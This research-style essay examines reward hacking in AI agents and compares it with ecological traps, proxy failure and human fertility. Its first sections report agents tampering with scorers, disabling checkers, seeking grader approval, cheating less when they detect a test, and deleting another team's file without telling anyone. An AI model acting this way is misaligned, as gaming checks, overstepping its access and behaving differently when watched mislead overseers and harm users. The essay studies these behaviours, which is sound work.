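These rates measure how often agents cheat, not how much harm they do. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That run raises the cheating rate no more than one in which an agent inflates a number that nobody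 will read, so a model with a rate of 8% could do more damage than one with a rate of 18%.

The rates also don't show whether a model that cheats on these tasks misbehaves on others. The headline of Cawley's (2026) report on the results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, implies that it does. That may well be right, given what happened to GPT-4.1.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's tests, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different set of tests in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment designed to tempt agents into cheating, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the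 previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work. Still, if a model cheats less when it detects that it is being tested, its rate in tests will underestimate how often it cheats at work.

Cheating can also go undetected. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to monitor its evaluations for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

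Information about severity is scarcer. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted by the damage described. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, 17% damage that took real effort to fix, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that padded its work, and only 6% of the complaints concern reward hacking. The complaints suggest, roughly, that most misbehaviour by agents does little lasting damage but a small part does serious harm, a difference that an average rate would not show.

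### A narrow trick or a view of itself

Reward hacking may stay narrow in one model and spread in another because training can teach different lessons. A model may learn only a narrow trick, which reappears only where the same trick works. Or it may learn a view of what sort of agent it is. A model that has cheated thousands of times against its instructions may come to behave like a cheat in general, even in conversations where there is nothing to gain.

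The goblins fit the first explanation. A turn of phrase passed from one set of training data to the next, and we don't need to suppose that the model saw itself as fond of goblins. Some of the results from *Countdown-Code* fit it too. After seeing o4-mini's examples, Qwen2.5-7B disabled the checker in nearly all its hacks. A smaller model that had found its own way to cheat changed the target in all its hacks and never touched the checker. The examples had taught a particular method as well as the willingness to use it. In Vaid's networks, cheating disappeared on the next problem, which is also hard to reconcile with a lasting change in the agents' character, though nobody had trained those agents to cheat.

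The permission result is the best evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic's model learned the same tricks with or without the added line, and used them almost all the time in training. If the tricks were all it had learned, the line should have made no difference to its behaviour elsewhere. The difference makes sense if breaking a rule and following an odd instruction teach a model different things about itself. *School of Reward Hacks* also supports this explanation, since learning tricks for scoring well on a poem would not by itself lead a model to give advice about poison. Research on training good behaviour supports it too. For example, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) found that training a model to give good ethical advice improved the model's own conduct.

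Permission seems to have had the opposite effect in Vaid's experiments, where agents cheated more when something suggested that cheating was allowed. The two results are compatible because permission can make a model more willing to cheat on the current task and, if given during training, can also reduce what the model learns from that cheating about how to behave elsewhere.

*Shallow Beliefs* poses a difficulty for the second explanation. It also tried to inoculate a model by training it on synthetic documents instead of adding a line to its prompt. The model's behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the intended belief, but the misalignment still spread. Perhaps the belief was too superficial to matter, as the title implies. Or perhaps inoculation prompting works mainly by tying the bad behaviour to the prompt, as it appears to have done in *Countdown-Code*, and depends less on the model's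 view of itself.

Some of the spread may instead come from a model learning to work out what its grader rewards and to supply it, whatever the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from a narrow habit such as always telling the test software to skip difficult tests. In one of the paper's examples, a partly trained OpenAI model had to give a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

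To measure the tendency, the researchers make two copies of a model and train them on documents with opposite claims. One copy reads that graders reward a certain feature, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. The *grader gap* is

(how often the first copy uses the feature) − (how often the second copy does).

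If the first copy used the compact form in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points. The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that followed the leadership. Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because a model might otherwise adopt the feature after inferring that everyone wanted it.

Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow over the course of reinforcement learning in a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, while the influence of other authorities stayed fairly flat. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and changed far less in the other, which matched Redwood's impression that the second model had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

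Reward-seeking would explain why one model exploited biases it had only read about, and why another went from disabling a checker to copying answers out of tests. It doesn't explain GPT-4.1's talk of dictatorship or its advice on poisoning well, because no grader was rewarding them in those conversations. A change in the kind of agent the model acts as remains the better explanation for that sort of misconduct, though nobody yet knows how such a change happens.

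A team that finds a hack can use these differences to test how broad the problem is. If a coding model copies answers out of tests, the team can give it coding tasks with no visible tests, then tasks with another kind of score, and then ordinary conversations and long agentic tasks with no visible score. If the misbehavior stops when the tests are no longer visible, it is probably a narrow trick. If it continues under another kind of score, that suggests reward-seeking, and if it appears even with no visible score, that suggests something broader.

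The last step is the hardest, because the model may believe that someone is grading it even when no score appears. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without that tool. The researchers had led one copy of the model to believe that graders reward honesty and another that they reward finishing by any means. This belief had little effect on whether the model kept its promise early in reinforcement learning, but a large effect late in training.

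## Compare with animals whose preferences misfire in new environments

In this comparison, reproductive fitness is the intended target, an evolved preference is the learned proxy, and a rapid change in the animal's surroundings is the distribution shift. Animals have no grader to please, and biologists can count the deaths and lost offspring that a misfiring preference causes.

An animal usually can't observe how a choice will affect its fitness. A bird that picks a nest site in May doesn't know how much food its chicks will have in June. It relies on a *cue*, something it can perceive now that was associated with good results in the past. Many aquatic insects, for example, find water by the polarized light it reflects. Before roads and large windows, few other surfaces reflected light this way, so insects that followed the cue generally laid their eggs in water.

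*The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent growth* (Hale, Colombo et al., 2019) describes how such insects now lay eggs on roads and buildings, where the eggs die. *Trapped by habitat choice* (Mortier and Bonte, 2020) mentions caddis flies that mate and lay eggs on panes of glass. A road beside a stream is a distinguishing situation, and the insect may well choose the road, because some artificial surfaces polarize light more strongly than a stream does. Biologists use the term *supernormal stimulus* for an artificial cue that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. A sack of dust in a cupboard would be similar for the robot that learned to collect dust, since it offers more of the proxy than any dirty floor in training.

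### Choosing the worse habitat

An *ecological trap* is a habitat that animals choose even though they would survive or reproduce better in another habitat within reach. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, distinguish two kinds of trap, following Robertson and Hutto (2006). In a *severe* trap, animals prefer the worse habitat, and in an *equal-preference* trap, they choose it as readily as the better one.

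The red-backed shrike, a songbird that winters in southern Africa, appears to face a severe trap in Belgium. It usually breeds on farmland with bushes, but in recent decades it has also moved into clearings cut in spruce plantations. Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues followed 118 sites of both kinds over three breeding seasons in *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* (2011). They couldn't offer the birds a controlled choice, so they inferred preference from which sites filled up first and which males got them. Males settled in the clearings more than three days earlier on average than on farmland, and those in the clearings had longer wings, a sign of age and probably of dominance.

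The birds nevertheless bred better on farmland in all three years. Nest success was about 8% higher there, successful nests held about half a nestling more, and the nestlings were in better condition. Hollander and colleagues suggest that the clearings resemble the gaps left by storms and fires in natural forests, where shrikes probably lived before there were farms. Nests in the clearings may be exposed to more predators, because the clearings have more forest edge and the birds there nest in young trees instead of thorny shrubs.

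The shrikes lose much less than an insect that lays its eggs on a road, and they may not lose anything relative to the baseline. A trap is defined by comparison with a better habitat within reach, so the definition resembles Neth's ideal loss. The clearings draw birds away from better sites if the farmland has room for every pair, but if the farmland is full, they give the remaining pairs somewhere to breed. Hollander and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure survival and can't say whether the population in the clearings would shrink without newcomers or is just the less productive of two healthy populations.

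### When a trap endangers a population

A trap's effect on a population depends on how many animals end up in it and how much each loses. Suppose a pair raises four young at a good site and fewer in a trap, and needs to raise two to replace itself. If a share p of sites are traps and each trap is a times as attractive as a good site, the chance that a pair chooses a trap is ap/(ap + 1 − p).

| Share of sites that are traps | Attractiveness compared with a good site | Young raised in a trap | Average young per pair |
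|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4 times | 1 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 4 times | 1 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 4 times | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The population grows in the equal-preference trap and shrinks in the severe one. But even a severe trap does little harm if traps are rare or affect each pair only slightly.

Hale and colleagues studied the same three factors in a much more detailed model. They generated 3,000 combinations of imaginary species and landscapes, with up to 50 habitat patches that varied in size, quality and position. They turned some patches into traps by lowering survival or reproduction there and making the patches more attractive. For each landscape, they calculated how fast the whole network of local populations would grow and how long it would last, with and without the traps. They discarded cases in which the animals would have declined anyway or no real trap had formed, which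 left 2,688 comparisons.

In the median case, the traps lowered the growth rate by 45%. The effects were worst when traps were common, attractive and harmful, a combination that Hale and colleagues call "triple jeopardy". Attractiveness affected the growth rate but had no clear effect on how long the population lasted, perhaps because the layout of the landscape mattered much more. An earlier model suggested that migratory songbirds would probably die out locally once traps made up more than 30% of their habitat, but this one showed no such threshold. Losses were larger for species that would otherwise have survived and reproduced well, because their rates of survival and reproduction had further to fall.

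The 45% reflects both bad choices and worse habitat. Turning a patch into a trap made it a worse place to live, so even animals that chose perfectly would have had less good habitat. Similarly, when an AI system does badly after a distribution shift, some of the loss may come from pursuing the wrong thing and some from the task having become harder for any system.

### Which traps last

A preference can become harmful even if the animal's environment doesn't change. Mortier and Bonte showed this by breeding two-spotted spider mites for ten generations. In each generation, they placed 100 females from each of 12 populations on a strip of film between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf, and checked a day later where the mites had gone. They bred only from mites that had chosen tomato in four populations, only from those that had chosen cucumber in another four, and alternated between the two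 in the last four. The next generation always grew up on tomato.

None of this selection changed the mites' choices, and all three groups preferred cucumber to tomato. At the start, females reproduced about equally well on both plants, so the preference did no measurable harm, although this comparison used the offspring of only eight females. By the end, they reproduced better on tomato, so the same preference led them to the worse plant.

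The mites had changed while the plants stayed the same. Mortier and Bonte think that chance genetic changes in small populations made the mites worse at living on cucumber, while constant exposure to tomato kept them adapted to tomato. So adaptation was only part of the cause, although the paper's subtitle describes the trap as "emerging from adaptation". Similarly, further training can turn a harmless learned proxy into a harmful one by changing what the system does well, even if the system's preference for the proxy stays the same.

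The mites probably kept their preference because they varied too little in the genes behind it. If the mites that chose tomato did so by chance, breeding from them would not pass the choice on. Preferences with a direct genetic basis are also generally slow to evolve, so Mortier and Bonte expect the traps these preferences cause to be stable.

Traps should fade faster when animals acquire a preference for the kind of place where they grew up. Suppose animals always return to the kind of habitat they were born in, 90% live in a trap, and those in the better habitat leave twice as many offspring. The ratio of well-placed to trapped animals then doubles each generation, and after four generations 64% live in the better habitat. The spider mites raised on tomato chose it more often than those raised on cucumber did, but this acquired preference wasn't strong enough to override their general tendency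 to choose cucumber. In the landscape model, a preference for the habitat of birth usually weakened the effect of traps, though it sometimes made them worse.

An animal could learn to avoid a trap within its lifetime if it survives its mistake and gets another chance. This rules out an insect that lays all its eggs on a road and then dies. A long-lived bird that loses one brood can learn from the loss, but this helps only if what it learns this year still holds next year.

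Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, tested this on red-necked grebes, which nest on carp ponds in eastern Poland. Farmers stock some ponds with newly hatched carp, which by early summer are a good size for chicks to eat. They stock others with year-old carp. Some of these are small enough for adult grebes to eat in spring, but they soon grow too big for chicks and deplete the insects and amphibians that the chicks could have eaten. The grebes show little or no preference between the two kinds of pond, so the second kind is close to an equal-preference trap.

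Of 40 pairs of grebes that had bred on a bad pond, 33 moved, and 25 of those chose a pond that had been good the year before. Many had visited their next pond while still raising chicks or just afterwards. But farmers often change the fish from one year to the next, and 26 of the 33 pairs that moved ended up on a bad pond again. Only 10 of the 40 pairs had a good pond the next year, compared with 21 if they had all stayed.

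The grebes follow the rule "stay after a success, move after a failure", which works well on natural lakes, where food changes more slowly. They use this rule to correct their mistakes, but it relies on last year's quality as a proxy for this year's, and farming has broken the link between the two on the carp ponds. Kloskowski argues that such a rule may be harder to unlearn than a single misleading cue, because it determines how the bird uses all its experience. A system that updates itself from feedback could have the same problem if conditions change between the feedback and the next decision.

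Some animals sample several places and judge how well they do in each, which is close to pursuing fitness directly. If the judgement is accurate, this avoids traps by definition. But it takes time and energy, and the animal must be able to move around and compare places. The mites wandered between the two leaves for the first few hours, probably to compare them, but most still ended up on cucumber.

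### Preferences that misfire without harm

The midge *Chironomus tepperi* may be an example of a harmless misfire, though clear examples are hard to find. Hale and colleagues offered females water from four wetlands that treat Melbourne's stormwater, two of which had high levels of metal pollution. The females laid the most eggs in water from the most polluted wetland. Yet every batch of eggs hatched, and unpublished data showed that larvae also survived well in sediment from all four wetlands.

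The preference was weak, since the only statistically clear difference was between the two polluted wetlands. It apparently didn't harm the midges, because they tolerate metals well, but the same two wetlands are ecological traps for frogs. A team that finds a strange preference in its system therefore can't tell from the preference alone whether it will do damage.

The midges avoided salt, but not strongly enough. When the researchers offered water at four levels of saltiness, the midges laid nearly 40% of their egg batches in the two saltiest, compared with the half expected from an even spread. About 70% of batches hatched in one of these and almost none in the other. At a lower salt level, every batch hatched but fewer adults emerged, a harm that a count of hatched eggs would have missed. Anyone who calls a preference harmless should therefore say how much of the life cycle they checked.

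In a few of the simulated landscapes, the population grew faster with traps than without them, though nobody has shown this in the field. It happened mainly when an attractive but only slightly worse patch lay in the middle of the network, and animals used it as a stepping stone between better patches. Such results were 19 times as likely when Hale and colleagues simulated mobile animals in good landscapes with few traps, each very attractive but lowering survival and reproduction by less than 10%.

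Research on evolutionary traps can't show what share of misfiring preferences are harmless. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic evolutionary trap as a preference for behaviour that lowers survival or reproduction, as when seabirds eat plastic they can't tell from food. A preference that misfires without lowering either is not a trap, so a survey of traps will leave it out however common it is.

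The harmful cases may also be a biased sample. Studies report severe traps more often than equal-preference ones, and Hale and colleagues ask whether severe traps are more common or just easier to notice. Researchers may also identify traps where there are none. Mortier and Bonte complain that researchers have been quick to blame a trap when they find animals in poor habitat, without checking what the animals prefer. The animals may have been unable to reach anywhere better.

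Such studies may miss patches that are naturally a little like traps, such as large patches of poor quality. More than 87% of the landscape model's simulations contained these patches, which made up about 38% of all patches on average. Their effects were weak when real traps were also present, and the researchers did not count them as traps because no change had made them misleading. The percentages depend on how the model assigns size and quality, so they are weak evidence about real landscapes. A better estimate would require choosing new cues or habitats without knowing their effects, then measuring preference and fitness in each. The wetland experiment came fairly close to this, although the researchers already knew that two of the sites were traps for frogs.

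### When someone gains from the proxy

A road doesn't become more attractive to insects because they lay eggs on it. Other proxies get worse because something responds to them. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give a general account of such cases. A *regulator* has a goal but can't observe it well enough to act on it directly, so it rewards or selects *agents* by a proxy. Neither needs to be a person or to intend anything. Pressure towards "proxy failure" arises under two conditions:

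- The proxy has consequences for the agents, through reward or selection.
- The system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well.

Both were true in Hanoi in 1902, when the colonial government paid one cent per rat tail. People cut off tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the reward, with the same result as in the cobra story.

John and colleagues use "failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, however small, so the word doesn't imply that the goal is less well met than before. The pressure may not cause any divergence if the proxy has a tight causal link to the goal, or if the regulator itself suffers when the proxy misleads it. For example, a company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing may go bankrupt, but a government office that does the same may carry on for years.

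They apply the account to addiction. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, serves as one of the brain's proxies for how valuable something is, and drugs can exploit it in the following way:

1. An unexpected reward normally causes a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the neural connections behind the action that led to it.
2. An addictive drug raises dopamine without anything useful having happened, so the brain strengthens the connections that lead to taking the drug.
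3. With repeated use, the brain becomes less sensitive to dopamine. The person needs larger doses, and other activities seem less worthwhile.
4. Drug-seeking takes up time and attention that the person needs for food, health and other people.

Addiction therefore combines a shortcut to the proxy with competition for limited resources. The harm isn't inevitable, since most people restrain such impulses day to day, with help from laws and social pressure.

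The peacock's tail is a harder case. A peahen can't observe a male's genes, so she chooses by his plumage, and selection then favours males with more impressive plumage whether or not their genes are better. The best evidence that males fake such signals comes from other animals. Many female fish and birds prefer redder males, whose colour usually comes from pigments thought to indicate good condition. Some male fish make a different red pigment that may take less effort to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment. This shows that the signal has become less reliable, but not that females who follow it leave fewer descendants.

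Biologists disagree about how often such signals mislead. Some argue that natural selection would have removed preferences for unreliable signals, or that only healthy males can sustain a demanding display. Others think that a preference and a display can drive each other to extremes whether or not the display indicates quality. One reply to John and colleagues argues that even this runaway process is not a failure. There is a good case for that view if the target is reproductive fitness, because a female who picks a showy mate tends to have showy sons, who will attract mates. The tail may then be a good guide to how many grandchildren she will have, even if it is a poor guide to health.

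In another reply, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) argues that having many different proxies limits the damage. The brain has separate circuits for goals such as eating, drinking and mating, and each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness. Together they serve fitness better than any one of them would if pushed to the extreme. In addiction, one goal dominates the others.

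This is plausible as long as the proxies go wrong in different circumstances. Three independent cues that are each misleading 10% of the time will all mislead an animal only once in 1,000 choices, but if a single change spoils all three, they will mislead it once in 10. The grebes had two cues, the food on a pond in spring and the pond's quality the year before, and fish farming made both unreliable. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues support their argument with examples from brains, human groups and game-playing programs, but they don't measure how much protection diversity gives.

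A further reply is that heuristics, or rules of thumb, also rely on proxies, but feedback doesn't make them fail, perhaps because a successful heuristic involves no conflict between the goals of regulator and agent. For example, someone can catch a ball by running so that it stays at a constant angle in their view. The angle is only a proxy for where the ball will land, but the ball has no goals that could conflict with the catcher's.

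Heuristics can still fail when the environment changes, as the grebes' rule did. But the farmers who restock the ponds aren't trying to attract grebes, and a pond that misleads the birds doesn't become more misleading as a result. By contrast, a male bird that attracts mates with a false signal leaves more sons who can do the same.

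## Judge the human case: sex, status and fewer children

People argue more about misfiring preferences in humans than in any other animal. Humans enjoy sex but use contraception, and they compete for status in ways that can delay having children. Some AI safety researchers treat this as the best-documented case of a learned proxy diverging from its target, while others think human evolution went remarkably well.

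The target in this dispute is usually *inclusive genetic fitness*. It counts the offspring an individual would have without help from others, plus the extra offspring it enables relatives to have, weighted by how closely related they are. A full sister has a weight of one half, so if a childless woman's help lets her sister raise two extra children, that adds as much to the woman's inclusive fitness as one child of her own. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in an early essay on Read the Sequences that what matters is shared variation within a breeding population, not simply the share of DNA in common, since chimpanzees share 95% of our genes.

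### The argument from evolution

The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants.
2. Nobody could aim at inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept. People instead evolved desires, such as hunger, lust and ambition, that tended to lead to descendants.
3. When people became able to understand fitness and to transform their surroundings, they kept the old desires and didn't adopt fitness as a goal.
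4. An AI system trained hard towards one target may likewise become very capable while pursuing something else.

Nate Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that humans don't literally maximize fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. He imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer would accept, but most people would be horrified.

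People's behavior also supports the first claim. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children, a strategy hardly any other man attempts. In a comment on Soares's post, Ben Pace suggests that many women could have 50 to 100 children by paying surrogates to carry their eggs. Shoshannah Tekofsky replies that a woman who tried this would face a severe backlash, and her children might too. That is a fair objection to large-scale surrogacy, but it doesn't explain why so few men donate sperm.

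The second claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included good outcomes only in the way that human values include fitness. Soares expects small differences between goals to matter more as an agent gains the power to reach extreme outcomes, but accepts that this second claim is more open to dispute. It doesn't follow from the first claim. If people fall far short of the highest possible fitness, the ideal loss is large, in Neth's terms, but fitness may not have fallen below any baseline.

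Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in the fourth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Lawfare's review cites the example of people craving ice cream and Doritos. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), adds the artificial sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception, all of them tastes that would have been very hard to predict from knowing how humans evolved. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said the lesson is that an AI that mostly does what people want in training may not do what they want at all once it is more capable.

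The book makes a stronger claim, that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). The human case can show that a proxy may diverge from its target, but not that this is nearly certain, because it is a single case and people disagree about how it turned out.

### Three ways to keep score

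Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that only the score matters, and that humans have one of the highest ever. Measuring the score in copies of human genes, Cannell puts humanity more than 10,000 times above the level expected of a typical great ape species. We have also found no ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, as we might have if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing. This is weak evidence, though, because we know of only one species on one planet that has built cities.

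One reply under Cannell's post is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Such genes can spread even when they harm the species. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers but also crowd everyone, and this crowding cuts everyone's offspring by 20% once the whole population carries the gene. The gene will spread to everyone, and each individual will then leave 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before. A previously stable population would shrink by 12% per generation.

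A second commenter objects that relative frequency doesn't work as a measure of success, because a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. Cannell replies that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans don't count as a failure. Relative frequency better describes what selection does within a population, but it is a poor proxy for what the designers of an AI want, because one gene variant can gain frequency only if another loses it, whereas everyone's welfare can rise together. A head count is closer to that kind of target, though it only measures success so far.

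A second measure, the number of children per person, makes humans look less successful. Another commenter under Cannell's post gives a world average of 2.3 children per woman, compared with the 2.1 usually quoted as enough to keep a population stable, and notes that many developed countries are below that. In an interview with Life and Letters (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Mike Geruso argue that persistently low birth rates will lead to global depopulation. At 1.7 children per woman, for instance, each generation would be about 81% as large as the one before, and the tenth would be about 12% of the original size.

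Comparing births alone exaggerates the change, however. Human numbers grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so on average only about two of a woman's children can have lived to become parents. A woman who had five children and lost three left as many survivors as a woman today who has two and loses none. People today have far fewer children than modern conditions would allow, but the number who survive is not so far below the long-run average.

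Low fertility may also correct itself. Tekofsky argues that contraception selects for wanting children, since a desire for sex no longer reliably produces them. If 1% of a population had 4 children per woman, the rest had 1.6, and every child copied its parents, the first group would make up about half the population after five generations. But many children don't copy their parents. A commenter on Cannell's post argues that the differences between high- and low-fertility groups are mostly cultural and so open to outside influence.

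The third yardstick, fitness forgone, gives the bleakest result. Someone with two children has 0.2% of the 1,000 that the Dutch donor may have. But this measures what one person could do while others behave normally. Every child needs a mother as well as a father, so men can't all have 1,000 children. Adding up what each man forgoes would greatly overstate what the species forgoes.

### What small families did for their descendants

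Having fewer children might still raise fitness in the long run, because parents can spend more on each child, and those children may then be better placed to raise families of their own. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that modern family sizes could be adaptive for this reason. Early work on this idea was largely theoretical, as *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes, because testing it requires records that cover several generations.

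Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They had information about these people's parents and traced the group's registered descendants to the end of 2009, by which time many of those born at the hospital had great-grandchildren. The parents had 3.2 children on average, the people born at the hospital had 1.7, and their children had 1.8.

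Growing up in a small family helped with status. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families of seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. All three comparisons adjust for the parents' social position. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off, and they persisted but weakened over later generations. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the people born in the hospital, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

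The extra status did not lead to more descendants. Children in large families died at higher rates, but in later generations the descendants of small families had no advantage in survival, marriage or number of children.

To compare long-run fitness, Goodman and colleagues took each living descendant of a person born in the hospital, estimated how many more children that descendant would have at 2009 birth and death rates, and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. They then added up the results. Suppose someone's children are all past childbearing, but there are four grandchildren who can each expect one more child, and two great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. The score is

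4 × 1 × ¼ + 2 × 1.8 × ⅛ = 1.45.

This score rose in a straight line with the number of children, with no sign of levelling off even among people with the most children. If having a small family led to more descendants in the long run, the score would have peaked at some moderate number. The result is less surprising given how large the advantage of a small family would have to be. For two children to produce as many grandchildren as four, each would need to have twice as many children as they would have had in the larger family.

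This is strong evidence against the idea that small families maximize fitness, at least over a century in a rich country. Wealth might matter more over a longer period that included a famine or a war. The study also counted only direct descendants, so its measure of fitness excludes the help a childless aunt gave in raising her nieces. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that it covers one group of births in one part of a country with a generous welfare state.

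Having fewer children may have increased fitness in harsher conditions. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) reports evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and their later success among eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns, who lived before modern healthcare. *Life-history tradeoffs in a historical population (1896–1939) undergoing rapid fertility decline* found no such trade-off in later birth records. The same tendency to have only as many children as one can provide for could therefore have increased fitness in one century and reduced it in the next.

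### Births fell before the pill

The decline in family size began long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, so contraception, the most popular example in this debate, can't explain how it started. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* dates the start of the fall in most European countries, from typically more than five children per mother to fewer than three, to the second half of the nineteenth century. *How investment in children shape fertility choices of families* puts the first signs even earlier. Richer families used to have more children, but this pattern began to reverse around the 1830s, and by the 1860s rising affluence clearly went with fewer children in developed countries.

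Researchers still disagree about what caused fertility to decline. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several competing explanations. One is that contraception separated sex from reproduction faster than evolution could respond. Another is that labour markets began to reward education, so parents invested in their children's skills. *Current global status of male reproductive health* lists contraception, falling child mortality, the cost of housing and longer education as factors. The wish for smaller families seems to have come first, and modern contraception then made it much easier to fulfil.

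That history supports an objection from Kaj Sotala, whom dynomight cites as somewhat disagreeing with the post. Sotala argues that people have always limited the size of their families, in some foraging societies by killing or neglecting newborns. On this view, natural selection favoured many separate desires, including those for sex and for children, and a tendency to weigh them according to circumstances, rather than a single goal that people later abandoned. People still have those desires and weigh them.

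Sotala also argues that selection has no single target. It favoured pale peppered moths in clean woodland, dark ones when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones again when the air cleared. This part of the argument is weaker, because survival and reproduction explain all three phases. dynomight makes a similar point about people. Someone may be very good at making attractive people laugh, but the genes behind this won't spread unless that person has children.

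Still, Sotala seems right that the desires have lasted. dynomight scored how strongly modern people pursue seven evolved goals compared with their ancestors, and gave status 10 out of 10, finding a mate 8, parenting 7 and friendship 6. The seven scores averaged 8.2, though dynomight admits making them up. Even exact scores would show only that people still pursue the proxies, and someone can pursue status at full strength and have no children as a result.

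### What each preference costs now

We can judge each preference separately by comparing a person today with someone in the same surroundings who has a much weaker version of that preference. The table gives rough judgements.

| Preference | Likely effect on number of children today | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Small loss, if any | Low |
| Sex | Gain | Fairly high |
| Status | Loss for many women, mixed for men | Moderate |
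| Wanting children | Gain | High |
| Investing heavily in each child | Loss | Fairly high |
| Art and entertainment | Small loss, if any | Low |

A taste for sugar harms health, but heart disease and type 2 diabetes mostly develop after people have had their children. Obesity can make conception harder, so the taste may still reduce how many children people have. Sucralose is a poor example of a harmful proxy. It satisfies the taste without supplying the energy that once made the taste useful, but a well-fed person doesn't need that energy and may be better off without it.

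Sex is the example people most often misjudge. Contraception has greatly weakened the link between the desire for sex and having children, but the desire itself doesn't reduce the number of children people have. A couple who use contraception would have no more children if they lost interest in sex, and the desire still leads to many unplanned pregnancies. The desire could reduce births if pornography and other substitutes lead people to stop looking for partners. dynomight mentions such substitutes, but attributes some decline in interest in finding a mate to the huge range of competing activities. It is unclear how many births either has prevented.

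The effect of status on reproduction depends on whether one looks at having it or striving for it. Having high status still seems to help men reproduce. Liu and Lummaa (2013) cite findings that low-status Swedish men aged 45 to 55 were at high risk of having no marriage partner, and that lower-status men in seven other countries, including Brazil and the United States, were also more likely never to have married. In the Uppsala data, people from higher-status families had more children, especially the men, largely because many low-status men had none.

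But striving for status takes time, and for women the timing matters more. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes education and career development as investments that delay childbirth and reduce fertility. According to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, women's fertility falls dramatically after the age of 38, so delaying childbirth can easily mean having fewer children. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that Chilean women of higher socioeconomic position had fewer children. Causation may partly run the other way, since a woman with fewer children has more time for a career. The effect also depends on how a society awards status. If status went to people with large families, the same ambition would raise fertility.

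Caring about children affects birth rates in two opposite ways. The desire to have them is probably the main reason birth rates haven't fallen much further, and dynomight points to people who freeze their eggs or go through difficult fertility treatment. But caring about each child's prospects can lead parents to have fewer. If a couple have 40 hours a week for childcare and believe each child needs 10, they have time for four children. If they come to believe each child needs 20, they have time for two.

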